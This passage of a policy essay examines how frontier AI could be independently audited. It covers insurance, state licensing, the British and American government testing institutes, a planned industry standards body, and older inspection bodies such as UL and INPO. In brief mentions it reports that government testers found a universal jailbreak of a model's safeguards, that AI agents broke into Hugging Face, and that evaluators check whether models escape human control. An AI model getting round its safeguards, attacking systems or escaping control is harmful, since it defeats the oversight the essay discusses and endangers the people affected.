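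Supporters add that legislators and officials know less about frontier AI than the people who build it, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, also argue that the FRONTIER Act would turn verification into a field of its own, attracting engineers, security researchers and auditors. They think METR, Apollo, SecureBio and large audit firms already have much of the expertise but lack a system that requires and pays for their work. Neither writer is neutral, since Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, backed SB 813 and Hadfield advised on California's November plan. Still, a legal duty to buy audits would give researchers more confidence that a job at an evaluator will exist in five years.

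The theory depends on the government being able to tell good IVOs from bad ones by their results. This works for minor failures, which happen often enough to count, but poorly for catastrophes. For example, a strict IVO's clients might each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe per year, and a lax IVO's clients a 1 in 100 chance. If each IVO oversees six developers for five years, or 30 developer-years, the chance of no catastrophe is about 97% (0.999³⁰) for the strict IVO and 74% (0.99³⁰) for the lax one. The government would therefore probably see no catastrophe under the lax IVO, even though it allowed ten times the risk.

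A government could instead judge an IVO by near misses, the quality of its reports or how many planted faults it found. Those measures are useful, but officials would need considerable technical skill to apply them. Regulatory markets reduce how much a government has to know about running AI safety day to day, but it still needs enough expertise to evaluate the IVOs.

### Developers choosing their own referees

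AI Frontiers' essay objects that in most of these schemes developers would select and pay the IVOs that certify them. The experiment in Gujarat strongly supports this objection. A licence sets a minimum standard for IVOs, but if officials rarely check on them, competition can push them all down towards that minimum.

The essay's alternative is compulsory liability insurance. Developers would have to insure against harm caused by their models, so an insurer that misjudged the risk could lose its own money.

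Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer needs $10 billion of cover. If the chance of a full claim in a year is 1 in 1,000, the insurer would pay out an average of $10 million a year and might charge $15 million. If its evaluator missed a fault that made the true chance 1 in 100, the average payout would be $100 million, and the insurer would lose an average of $85 million a year. The insurer therefore has good reason to hire an evaluator who looks for faults, and to refuse cover if the developer keeps that evaluator out. Developers would then have to give evaluators access to do business, even if no law listed which records evaluators could see.

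Insurance could also suit new evaluators. Their client would be an insurer instead of the developer, and the insurer would value accuracy more than a good relationship with the company under inspection. It might hire a three-person team that was very good at breaking into AI systems, even if no developer had heard of the team.

Insurance is weakest against the largest risks. The insurer's loss stops at $10 billion, so it has no financial reason to prefer a $10 billion disaster to a $1 trillion one. An insurer that charges too little may also look successful for years, because even with a 1 in 100 chance of a claim each year, there is about a 90% chance of none in a decade. Developers would also choose the insurers that select the evaluators, and some insurers might compete by demanding less of developers.

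Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers can't price catastrophic AI risk today because they have no trusted outside evaluations, and that verification would let an insurance market emerge. AI Frontiers' essay proposes the reverse order, using insurance to produce honest verification. Both could be partly right, since a government could license a pool of IVOs and have insurers choose from it. That would apply insurers' money to damage with measurable losses, such as that from the attack on Hugging Face. For disasters that no insurer could pay for, the public would still need a regulator able to stop a model.

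### Many states, many rules

States other than California are also acting. Illinois has passed S.B. 315, which Mondaq's *AI* (2026) calls the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. According to AI Frontiers' essay, Connecticut has created a pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and Virginia is studying the idea.

Industry groups object to this growing patchwork of state rules. A developer releases the same model across the country, and it could have to pay several auditors to examine the same controls under different definitions. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would have addressed this by overriding state laws on AI development for three years. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's leaked bill would also override some state laws, though the company said the bill's wording was not precise enough and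 promised to rewrite it. By December, however, none of the three leading federal bills would override stronger state laws.

The objection has some merit, and small evaluators have more reason to raise it than developers do. If each state's licence cost an evaluator $50,000 a year in fees, legal advice and paperwork, and ten states required one, the total would be $500,000 a year. That is trivial for a frontier developer or a firm like Accenture. But an evaluator with five employees and AVERI's budget of about $464,000 per employee would spend more than a fifth of its budget on licences.

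Duplication between state rules is a reason for states to accept one another's licences and audits, but a much weaker reason to have no licences at all. SB 813 already requires California's agency to follow existing professional standards where it can and to accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements. A federal override would remove the duplication faster, but if the federal replacement was weak, evaluators could lose the only legal authority they had.

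### How a licence helps and hinders newcomers

A licence gives a new evaluator a public body's statement that it is competent, which it can't easily get by itself. It can then approach a developer, an insurer or a donor without already knowing someone there. The Toronto studies suggest that such recognition may also help it survive.

Of California's two tiers, designation as an IVO carries more of this recognition because the state has judged the organization's expertise. Registration under AB 1405 carries much less, and the state must post a prominent statement that it doesn't endorse the auditors on its register. Some customers will miss the distinction, which could benefit a weak auditor as much as a good one.

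The cost of recognition is mostly fixed, so it falls hardest on the smallest applicants. The fee may be the smallest part, since an evaluator also needs written procedures, secure systems, a conflict policy and someone to keep the records. The duty to keep evidence for ten years is especially awkward for a new organisation, which may not last that long. If an evaluator closes in its third year, someone will have to protect a developer's confidential material for another seven, and AB 1405 doesn't specify who. A developer could reasonably prefer an auditor that looks certain to stay in business.

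Accountants have an easier path than nonprofits under AB 1405, which treats licensed accountants and their firms as meeting its requirements on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards. The state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. Those standards are demanding, but an accounting firm has already paid for the training, lawyers and record-keeping that a nonprofit would still have to pay for. SB 813's rule on reusing earlier audits is sensible, but it also favors established firms, because it saves money mainly for companies that have already bought audits and for the firms that sold them.

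Connecticut's limit of five IVOs could be an even greater barrier. A state can supervise a small number more easily during a pilot, but once five have been approved, no other applicant can be, however good it is. The first five also gain experience that a later, larger scheme may require.

States can reduce these costs without accepting poor work. They could offer a provisional licence for a narrow task, such as testing one kind of safeguard, and have an established IVO check the results. They could also run a secure archive to take over an evaluator's records if the evaluator closed. The surcharge proposed in the November plan could fund this archive instead of a public cloud, so that money raised from audits would help new auditors get started.

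## New bodies founded by governments and by the companies

Since 2023, governments and developers have also founded bodies to check frontier AI. These bodies began with a powerful sponsor, unlike the small newcomers that licensing rules burden. If a barrier stops the sponsored bodies too, it must have some cause other than being an outsider.

The table compares two government institutes with two industry bodies as of early December 2026. The British budget is an estimate from AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, which puts the American centre's budget of $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British institute's.

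| Body | Founded | Money | Staff | Power to compel developers | How it gets models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | About $80 million a year | Over 100 technical staff | None | Voluntary agreements |
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Announced in November 2023, under another name | $10 million a year | — | None | Voluntary agreements |
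| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | — | — | None | — |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | — | — | Undefined | Its planners haven't decided whether it will test models |

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified making the institute (since renamed) a public body on the grounds that only governments can run tests related to national security, which require very sensitive knowledge. For example, a tester judging whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon has to know which details would really help, and a nonprofit can't simply look those up.

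The AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the 2025–26 accounts of DSIT, the government department responsible for it. The institute has also recruited well, and its senior staff come from the same places as the nonprofits' staff. It says its chief technology officer previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Any criticism of METR for hiring people with such careers also applies to the institute.

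The institute cannot force developers to hand over their models for testing. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not let it test their models before release, although companies had agreed to this at a summit in November 2023 (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The committee wanted the government to name those developers. In January 2026 another MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models. The minister replied that the government doesn't give a running commentary on such tests (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). A developer can therefore refuse the British government without much fear that voters will hear of it, just as it can refuse a nonprofit bound by a confidentiality agreement.

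Even when the institute gets a model, it may not get what it needs to evaluate it properly. In April 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it more capable than any other model at individual hacking tasks. OpenAI was about to release the model and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past those safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers it had engaged had confirmed the fix. But the institute could not properly test the final safeguards, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported. OpenAI released the model anyway, and no rule required it to wait.

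METR had a very similar complaint about GPT-4 three years earlier, because it never tested the version OpenAI released. Unlike METR, the institute had government backing, so being a small outsider can't explain both cases. OpenAI need not have been unwilling, either, since any tester will be short of time when a developer changes its safeguards shortly before a release. A compulsory pause between the last change and the release would fix that, but neither METR nor the institute can impose one.

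### How Britain lost early access and got it back

Britain has no major AI developer, so its institute depends on foreign companies and the government that controls what those companies may share. This dependence seemed harmless in April 2026. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

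The position changed within two months. On 12 June the American government barred foreign nationals, including those working for American companies, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everybody the next day. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes.

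On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Later that month the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

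The institute kept some early access to models. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute could again evaluate leading models before release, and NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he had lobbied for the change. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute was by then testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When reporters asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

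A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners saw them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. That is a reasonable aim if a model can find flaws in government computers. But this explanation did not concern the quality of the institute's work, so the institute could not have avoided the block by running better tests or guarding its secrets more closely.

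### The American centre

Meanwhile, American testers gained priority access to new models. In 2024 the American centre, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* from NIST, the national standards agency and the centre's parent. Under an executive order of June 2026, companies would voluntarily let the American government preview models before any other trusted partner, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

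After the export dispute that summer, Anthropic also agreed to give federal agencies early access to its future models, according to *Trump administration lifts export bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5*. The agreement hardly seems entirely voluntary, since the government had just shown that it could take Anthropic's best models off the market. CAISI cannot demand access to a model, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which can restrict a company's exports. The British institute had about eight times CAISI's budget and still had to wait for access. In 2026, then, access depended more on a government's leverage over the developer than on the tester's money or skill.

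Access has done little to inform the public, because the centre has stopped publishing its safety research. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April, the Commerce Department hired one and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

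In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some people told AP that being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics feared that officials might soften its findings to please the industry. Both could happen, and outsiders can't check whether the critics are right as long as the findings stay unpublished.

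In June, a House committee approved a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A statute would at least make it harder for one administration to move or neglect the centre.

### The developers' own bodies

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum to work on safety and industry standards. Its members own the models, so it doesn't have outsiders' difficulty getting access to them. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want a new body with more power to enforce standards and possibly a direct role in testing, according to 李 (2026) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information. This suggests they don't think the Forum can fill that role.

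In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokers under government supervision. Developers would pay for it, the US government would back it, and independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later they would have to pass its tests to sell in the United States, as TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reported. Thirty days include about 21 working days, compared with the 20 that an independent evaluation often needs, according to AEF-1, and the four that SecureBio got with OpenAI's Astra.

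Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation. Neither version has been created. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李. The plan also lacked enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards first.

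OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies meant to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had not announced the launch of the body, SAFA, by early December.

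Under that plan, SAFA would:

- support third-party tests before release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should keep their earlier voluntary promises
- certify independent auditors

The last job, certifying evaluators, matters most to outsiders. A certificate that three leading developers accepted could help an unknown evaluator gain access faster than any state licence. But the companies under inspection would have a say in who is fit to inspect them, and a certifier that depends on them might be slow to approve an evaluator with a reputation for harsh reports. An independent majority on the board, as Hassabis proposed, would reduce that danger, and more so if the board also controlled a budget that no single company could cut.

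The working group's candidates for the top posts include Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies have approached both. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and investor David Friedberg were also on the list, though the group had not yet contacted everyone on it. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who heads METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the American government's centre. Barnes is a leading expert on evaluating frontier models, but appointing her would make her an adviser to the body that certifies METR and its competitors.

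Meta opposes a shared body. Zuckerberg argues that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, and Nvidia's Huang calls safety an engineering problem for companies to solve. Representatives of Meta and Nvidia nevertheless attended a White House meeting on 3 December at which signatories of the voluntary accord agreed to the 31 December deadline for hiring an external auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Opposing a shared body is compatible with accepting the deadline, because a company that hires its own auditor can choose the auditor and negotiate the terms.

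Some people in the industry worry that SAFA would become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open-weight models. Its planners don't expect to assess Meta or most open-weight developers at first. Those companies would avoid early tests, but if their models became capable enough, they could face standards that their rivals had written. For instance, OpenAI could easily follow a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model, but a company whose model anyone can download could not. Such a rule might be justified, but three companies that sell closed models shouldn't decide that. Giving open-weight developers seats on the board from the start, as Hassabis's proposal did, would partly address the worry.

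It is also unclear what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules. SAFA would copy FINRA's form but lack the support FINRA gets from government supervision. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the White House accord "no substitute for hard law", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). The same objection applies to SAFA, at least until Congress or a regulator makes its standards binding.

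### Who should do the most sensitive audits

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues argue in *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 conference paper, that governments should do the most sensitive work themselves. They compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, and found that public bodies were more involved where failures could be severe and hard to predict, where checking was difficult, and where auditors had to see sensitive information. Government inspectors play a large part in aviation safety and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Private auditors do most of the work on radio devices and company accounts, where there is far more to check and a mistake does less harm.

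By this logic, public bodies should be directly involved in tests of critical risks that require access to a model's internal workings. If an auditor discovers how to make a model design a pathogen, the report itself is dangerous, and a private auditor hoping for repeat work has a reason to play down the finding. Private auditors under public supervision could audit a developer's governance and most of its security, and run standard tests that only involve questioning the model.

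The comparison shows what governments usually do, but Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how effective each system was. They assume that a system works best when the type of auditor suits the risk, which is plausible but is also roughly what they would need to prove.

They also estimate, with similar caution, that a public body in a country like the United States would need hundreds of people to audit AI. A single threat could occupy up to a dozen of them. If CAISSI's costs per employee matched AVERI's, its $10 million would pay for about 21 people. Government salaries are usually lower, so CAISSI might be able to afford more people, but not hundreds.

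Recent events strengthen the case for outside bodies. In November METR said publicly that Anthropic's own risk report understated how fast AI was speeding up the company's research. By then the American government's centre had stopped publishing. Gadinis argues that AI companies need independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator that the White House controls. An outside body can also keep working when a new government loses interest in the subject, as long as its donors remain interested.

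As a compromise, a government could appoint outside specialists and give them the security clearances they need. Stein and colleagues consider such auditors suitable for the most critical work, alongside public bodies. An appointed specialist such as SecureBio could test a model for biological risks without the developer's permission, and the developer couldn't replace it with a more lenient one. Some conflicts of interest would remain, since many publicly appointed auditors also do consulting work. The appointment would also need to guarantee the specialists' right to publish whatever isn't dangerous, because a government that silenced its own institute could otherwise silence them too.

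In several of the industries Stein and colleagues studied, governments learned from years of close access, wrote clearer standards and then let private auditors do more. AI has partly reversed that order, because nonprofits were testing GPT-4 before either government institute existed. Governments could therefore learn much from METR and Apollo about how to inspect a developer, but they would have to write that knowledge into public standards before they could supervise audits by others.

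### What a powerful founder can and can't provide

A government can give a new body enough money if it wants to, as Britain did and the United States did not. In six months METR, which is outside government, secured commitments worth about seven times the yearly allocation of CAISI, the American government body.

Backing from governments or companies also helps a body get access to models through relationships. Both institutes obtained formal agreements with leading developers while the institutes were still new, and the Forum's members own the models. But access that rests on a relationship can end when someone more powerful objects. The June ban would also have affected bodies without such backing, since a nonprofit with British researchers would have faced the same nationality rule as the British institute.

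Neither a government nor a company can quickly create experienced evaluators. Collin Burns, whom the Commerce Department lined up and then dropped as director in April, had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the government was recruiting from the same small pool as METR. The work may also get more demanding. According to MLex, the British institute argued in July that cheaper evaluations can lead developers and policymakers to underestimate what models can do.

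The government institutes are more exposed to politics than the nonprofits. They can lose a director, their early access or their permission to publish if the White House changes its mind. Doubts about independence also remain, but they concern ministers and member companies rather than donors. Even Parliament has had trouble getting a prompt response from the British institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete on 7 September that its July request for a meeting had not been confirmed until that week.

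Neither institute can compel a developer to submit a model, and nobody has given SAFA that power. Narayan has declined to rule out a British law requiring tests before release, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported. Such a law could keep untested models off the British market, which would give developers a strong reason to cooperate, but the US government could still refuse to let an American company hand over its model.

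## How oversight bodies were founded in other industries

AI evaluators do not yet have power over a developer that wants to keep them out. Inspectors in some older industries have that power, or something close to it, and at least one of them started with much less than METR. In 1894 William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, opened a laboratory above a Chicago fire station with $350 worth of equipment, according to Brady's *129 Years*. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Brundage and colleagues report that UL's safety mark appears on 22 billion products a year.

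The table compares UL with five other bodies that gained authority in different ways. The last column gives the number of years from founding until a company could face consequences for a bad finding or for refusing to take part. The dates used are matters of judgement.

| Body | Founders | Trigger | First funding | How it got access | What made its findings bite | Years to real authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
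| Mannheim boiler association (later TÜV) | 22 businessmen, 1866 | A brewery boiler explosion | Members | Boiler owners joined and let its engineer in | State inspection duties | About 34 |
| Underwriters Laboratories | William Merrill, 1894 | Insurers' fear of electrical fires | Fire insurers and some manufacturers | Manufacturers submitted products and opened their factories | Insurers relied on its label | 12 |
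| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) | Three insurers' associations, 1959 | No single event | Car insurers | It can buy the cars | Published ratings that car buyers consult | 36 |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | US nuclear utilities, 1979 | The Three Mile Island accident | Member utilities | Every utility joined | Pressure from other utilities, insurance and a federal regulator | 9 |
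| Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) | Environmental groups, timber traders and others, 1993 | Campaigns against deforestation, and governments' failure to act | Foundations, WWF and the Austrian government | Forest managers wanted its label | Retailers' demand for certified wood | 3 |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | US Congress, 2002 | The collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals | A Treasury advance, then a compulsory fee | The law | Fines and bans | About 1 |

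### Owners and insurers who paid for accidents

On 28 January 1865 a steam boiler exploded in a Mannheim brewery, killing the attendant and seriously injuring four men. Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866* explains that Prussian officials had inspected boilers regularly since 1856, but the more liberal state of Baden had no inspections. A year after the explosion, 22 Baden businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. They followed an English model, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV*. English businessmen had founded the Manchester Steam Users Association, which TÜV Nord's *A brief history of the steam engine* calls the world's first technical inspection association.

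Only 22 boiler owners joined at first, persuaded by a fatal accident nearby. The rest joined only after Baden's trade ministry called on every owner to become a member, and in 1868 the association could finally employ an engineer, Carl Isambert. He found that many of the boilers had dangerous defects and that some owners didn't know how to run them safely. A year later he reported that none of the boilers he had inspected was at acute risk of exploding.

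Similar associations spread across Germany. By TÜV Rheinland's count, the country had 60,000 boilers and 18 explosions in 1879, and 140,000 boilers and 14 explosions twenty years later. The rate fell from 3 explosions per 10,000 boilers to 1. Better boilers probably account for some of the drop, though the associations also trained the workers who ran them. Around 1900 the German states began handing their inspection duties to the associations, which saved the states money and kept officials out of the factories.

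Underwriters Laboratories (UL) owed its start to insurers. According to its *Engineering Progress* (2016), fire insurers considered refusing to cover Chicago's 1893 world's fair because miles of untested wiring ran close to flammable jute and plaster. They brought Merrill from Boston to inspect it, and issued the policies partly because of his inspections. Afterwards, insurers and some electrical manufacturers backed his laboratory, which became UL. In 1895 it carried out 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

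Insurers funded William Merrill's Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and gave manufacturers a reason to want its approval, since they used its findings to judge the risk of fire. From 1906 UL labeled products that had passed its tests, and its inspectors visited factories to check that later batches were as good as the sample. Donors can fund AI evaluators, but few can make a developer worse off for failing a test. Insurers could do so if the proposals for compulsory AI insurance became law.

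In 1917 UL separated its finances from the insurers and began relying on manufacturers' fees, much as polluting factories in Gujarat paid their own auditors. Manufacturers paid whether or not their products passed, and about half failed. Councils of outside experts with no business interest in the result reviewed the laboratory's findings. Those safeguards probably helped, though this account comes from UL's own authorised history. Electrical fires were also common enough that insurers would soon have noticed if labelled products kept causing them, an advantage AI evaluators lack when they judge rare catastrophes.

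UL's early work on fireproof materials helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. Its tests correctly showed that asbestos resisted fire, but a fire test could not show that inhaling it was deadly. Similarly, an AI evaluator that checks only whether models escape human control could be right about every model it tests and still miss a different harm.

Car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959, and for its first decade it mainly supported other people's work on road safety. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, it became an independent research organisation in 1969 under William Haddon, who had been the first federal highway safety chief. Its early bumper tests led to a federal standard. It opened its own crash-test centre in 1992 and published its first crash ratings in 1995. About half the vehicles in that first test scored "marginal" or "poor", but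 virtually all vehicles have scored "good" in the same test since the 2013 model year.

IIHS (2026) estimates that design changes made in response to its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. IIHS compared death rates in cars rated good with those in cars rated worse, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of cars rated good had never risen. Some manufacturers would surely have improved their cars anyway, so the estimate is probably too high. But even a tenth as many lives saved would be an impressive return on the $600 million that insurers gave IIHS over those years.

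That $600 million comes to about $23 million a year, less than a third of what METR raised in commitments in six months of 2026. The comparison is rough, but a well-supported AI evaluator could match the budget IIHS used to change how the world's largest carmakers design their products. Not needing the carmakers' help was a bigger advantage for IIHS than its budget.

### Buying a car and getting inside a company

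A crash tester can buy a car from a dealer and drive it into a barrier without the manufacturer's consent. The manufacturer may not know about the test until it reads the result. The tested car is the same product that customers buy, and the manufacturer cannot alter it between the sale and the crash.

Anyone can also buy a subscription to a released AI model, so a new organisation could start at modest cost by publishing ratings of, say, how well each chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager. But the model stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can change it after the test. The organisation would have to repeat its tests often to know whether a rating still held.

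Much of what evaluators need isn't for sale. Brundage and colleagues list kinds of non-public information an auditor might use, including versions of the model with few safeguards, copies saved during training, board minutes, emails approving a release, and casual conversations with employees. No customer could have bought access to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A crash tester would have the same problem getting hold of a car that had run someone over inside the factory.

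The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has the kind of inside access that AI evaluators want. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities founded INPO that December. Executives from Duke Power and the Salt River Project had co-chaired its steering committee, according to the National Academies.

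According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, INPO inspects each nuclear site every two years with a team of about 20. The team spends two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two reviewing its findings. That is about 40 person-weeks on site, far more than METR and Redwood had inside OpenAI in the summer, though less than Apollo's planned four months there.

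INPO also got around the shortage of experts by borrowing staff from the industry. About a third of each inspection team are permanent inspectors, another third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. AI developers could hardly copy this, because they compete with each other. Most American utilities in 1979 had a monopoly in their own area, so an engineer from Chicago could learn how a Philadelphia plant worked without taking customers from Philadelphia's utility. OpenAI would lose a great deal if Anthropic's engineers spent two weeks reading its training records. The commission expected oil companies to have similar worries about trade secrets.

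INPO doesn't publish its grades. Once a year, its president meets privately with the chief executives of all the utilities and shows them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it to the others at the meeting, and a 5 triggers a shutdown. The utilities' mutual insurer can see the grades and charges more for plants with bad ones. INPO also tells the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, about serious problems at particular plants.

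This arrangement would break the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions on publication, yet it seems to have worked, because the findings reached people who could act on them. Utility executives had strong reasons to act, since another accident at any plant could have finished the whole industry. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a study based on more than 100 interviews, refers to this shared danger. AI developers share it to some extent, because a disaster caused by one company's model could bring harsh laws for all of them. But each might also gain customers from a rival's embarrassment.

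INPO took years to gain authority, even though every utility was a member. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, reports that some members challenged INPO during its first five years and senior executives responded by giving it more power. Wallace, a former nuclear executive, credits INPO with much of the industry's later improvement. Emergency shutdowns at a typical plant fell from about seven a year in the 1980s to none. Plants also had other reasons to improve, including a regulator and the cost of lost output.

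INPO was tested at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where its inspectors had been reporting serious problems since 1984, including staff asleep on the job. It was the federal regulator that ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, submitted a plan for reopening, an INPO panel put pressure on the company by condemning the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

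The commission also describes two cases in which self-policing replaced a regulator. In 2004 the SEC, the American financial regulator, let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". Electricity companies persuaded officials to accept a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch their standards body without government oversight, which looks more like these two cases than like INPO.

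### Bodies that check the auditors

FSC and the PCAOB mostly supervise other inspectors, so they are useful models for a body that would license AI evaluators.

FSC's supporters first tried to work through governments. In 1989 Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, proposed that the International Tropical Timber Organization study how to label wood from well-managed forests. Malaysia, Indonesia and Cameroon resisted, and the British delegation rewrote the proposal to remove any mention of certification or labels. Synnott, who became FSC's first director, recalls in *Some notes on the early years of FSC* (2005) that people who wanted certification concluded they would have to do it themselves.

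Forest certifiers were operating before anyone supervised them. In 1990 the Rainforest Alliance, a New York nonprofit, announced that state plantations in Java were "well-managed" under criteria it had written itself. Synnott says this decision caused grief later. AI evaluation is at a similar stage, with several respected organisations working to their own standards. Planners of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) began meeting in 1991 and held a founding assembly in Toronto in October 1993. The FSC approved its first four certifiers in February 1996, after its staff had visited most of the forests those certifiers had approved. A body that accredited AI evaluators would find this harder, because it would need the developers' permission to check an evaluator's work on site.

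The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) got its start-up money partly through luck. The MacArthur Foundation and the conservation group WWF paid for early consultations. Austria had set aside a budget for compulsory labels on tropical timber, but made the labels voluntary after Indonesia and Malaysia protested. WWF's Austrian branch then persuaded the government to give FSC some of that budget.

The Toronto assembly of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) nearly collapsed over who should have a say. Some environmental and social groups objected to timber businesses taking part at all. The compromise gave economic interests a quarter of the votes and social and environmental interests the rest, however many members each side recruited. Synnott writes that this made FSC extremely complicated to run but brought it support that no other forest certifier had. Consultants designing a similar council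 for fisheries watched FSC's contentious 1996 assembly and decided that their council should not have members.

The proposed certifiers for AI have not faced this problem yet, because so far the people planning them mostly agree with one another. Developers lead one planning group and evaluators lead the other. A certifier that gave developers, evaluators and the public fixed shares of the vote would take longer to set up, but critics of either group would find it harder to dismiss.

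FSC's authority came from retailers. In 1990 B&Q, a British home-improvement chain, decided to remove all environmental labels from its timber until there was one credible label. Retailers like B&Q gave forest managers a commercial reason to admit inspectors, and according to FSC's *Our History*, its network now covers more than 150 million hectares. But a logging company that sells to less demanding customers can ignore FSC. In 1991 the owner of one such company in Bolivia, who was felling his most accessible mahogany as fast as he could, told Synnott that he was bitterly hostile to certification.

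The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees all auditors of American public companies. Before it existed, the accounting profession paid for its own supervisor, the Public Oversight Board. In 2000 the profession refused to pay for the board's special reviews of whether large firms were obeying independence rules. In December 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and, as Koivula and Tlaie put it, looked the other way when signs of fraud appeared. The Public Oversight Board voted to dissolve itself, and Congress created the PCAOB in July 2002 after another huge fraud, at the telecoms company WorldCom.

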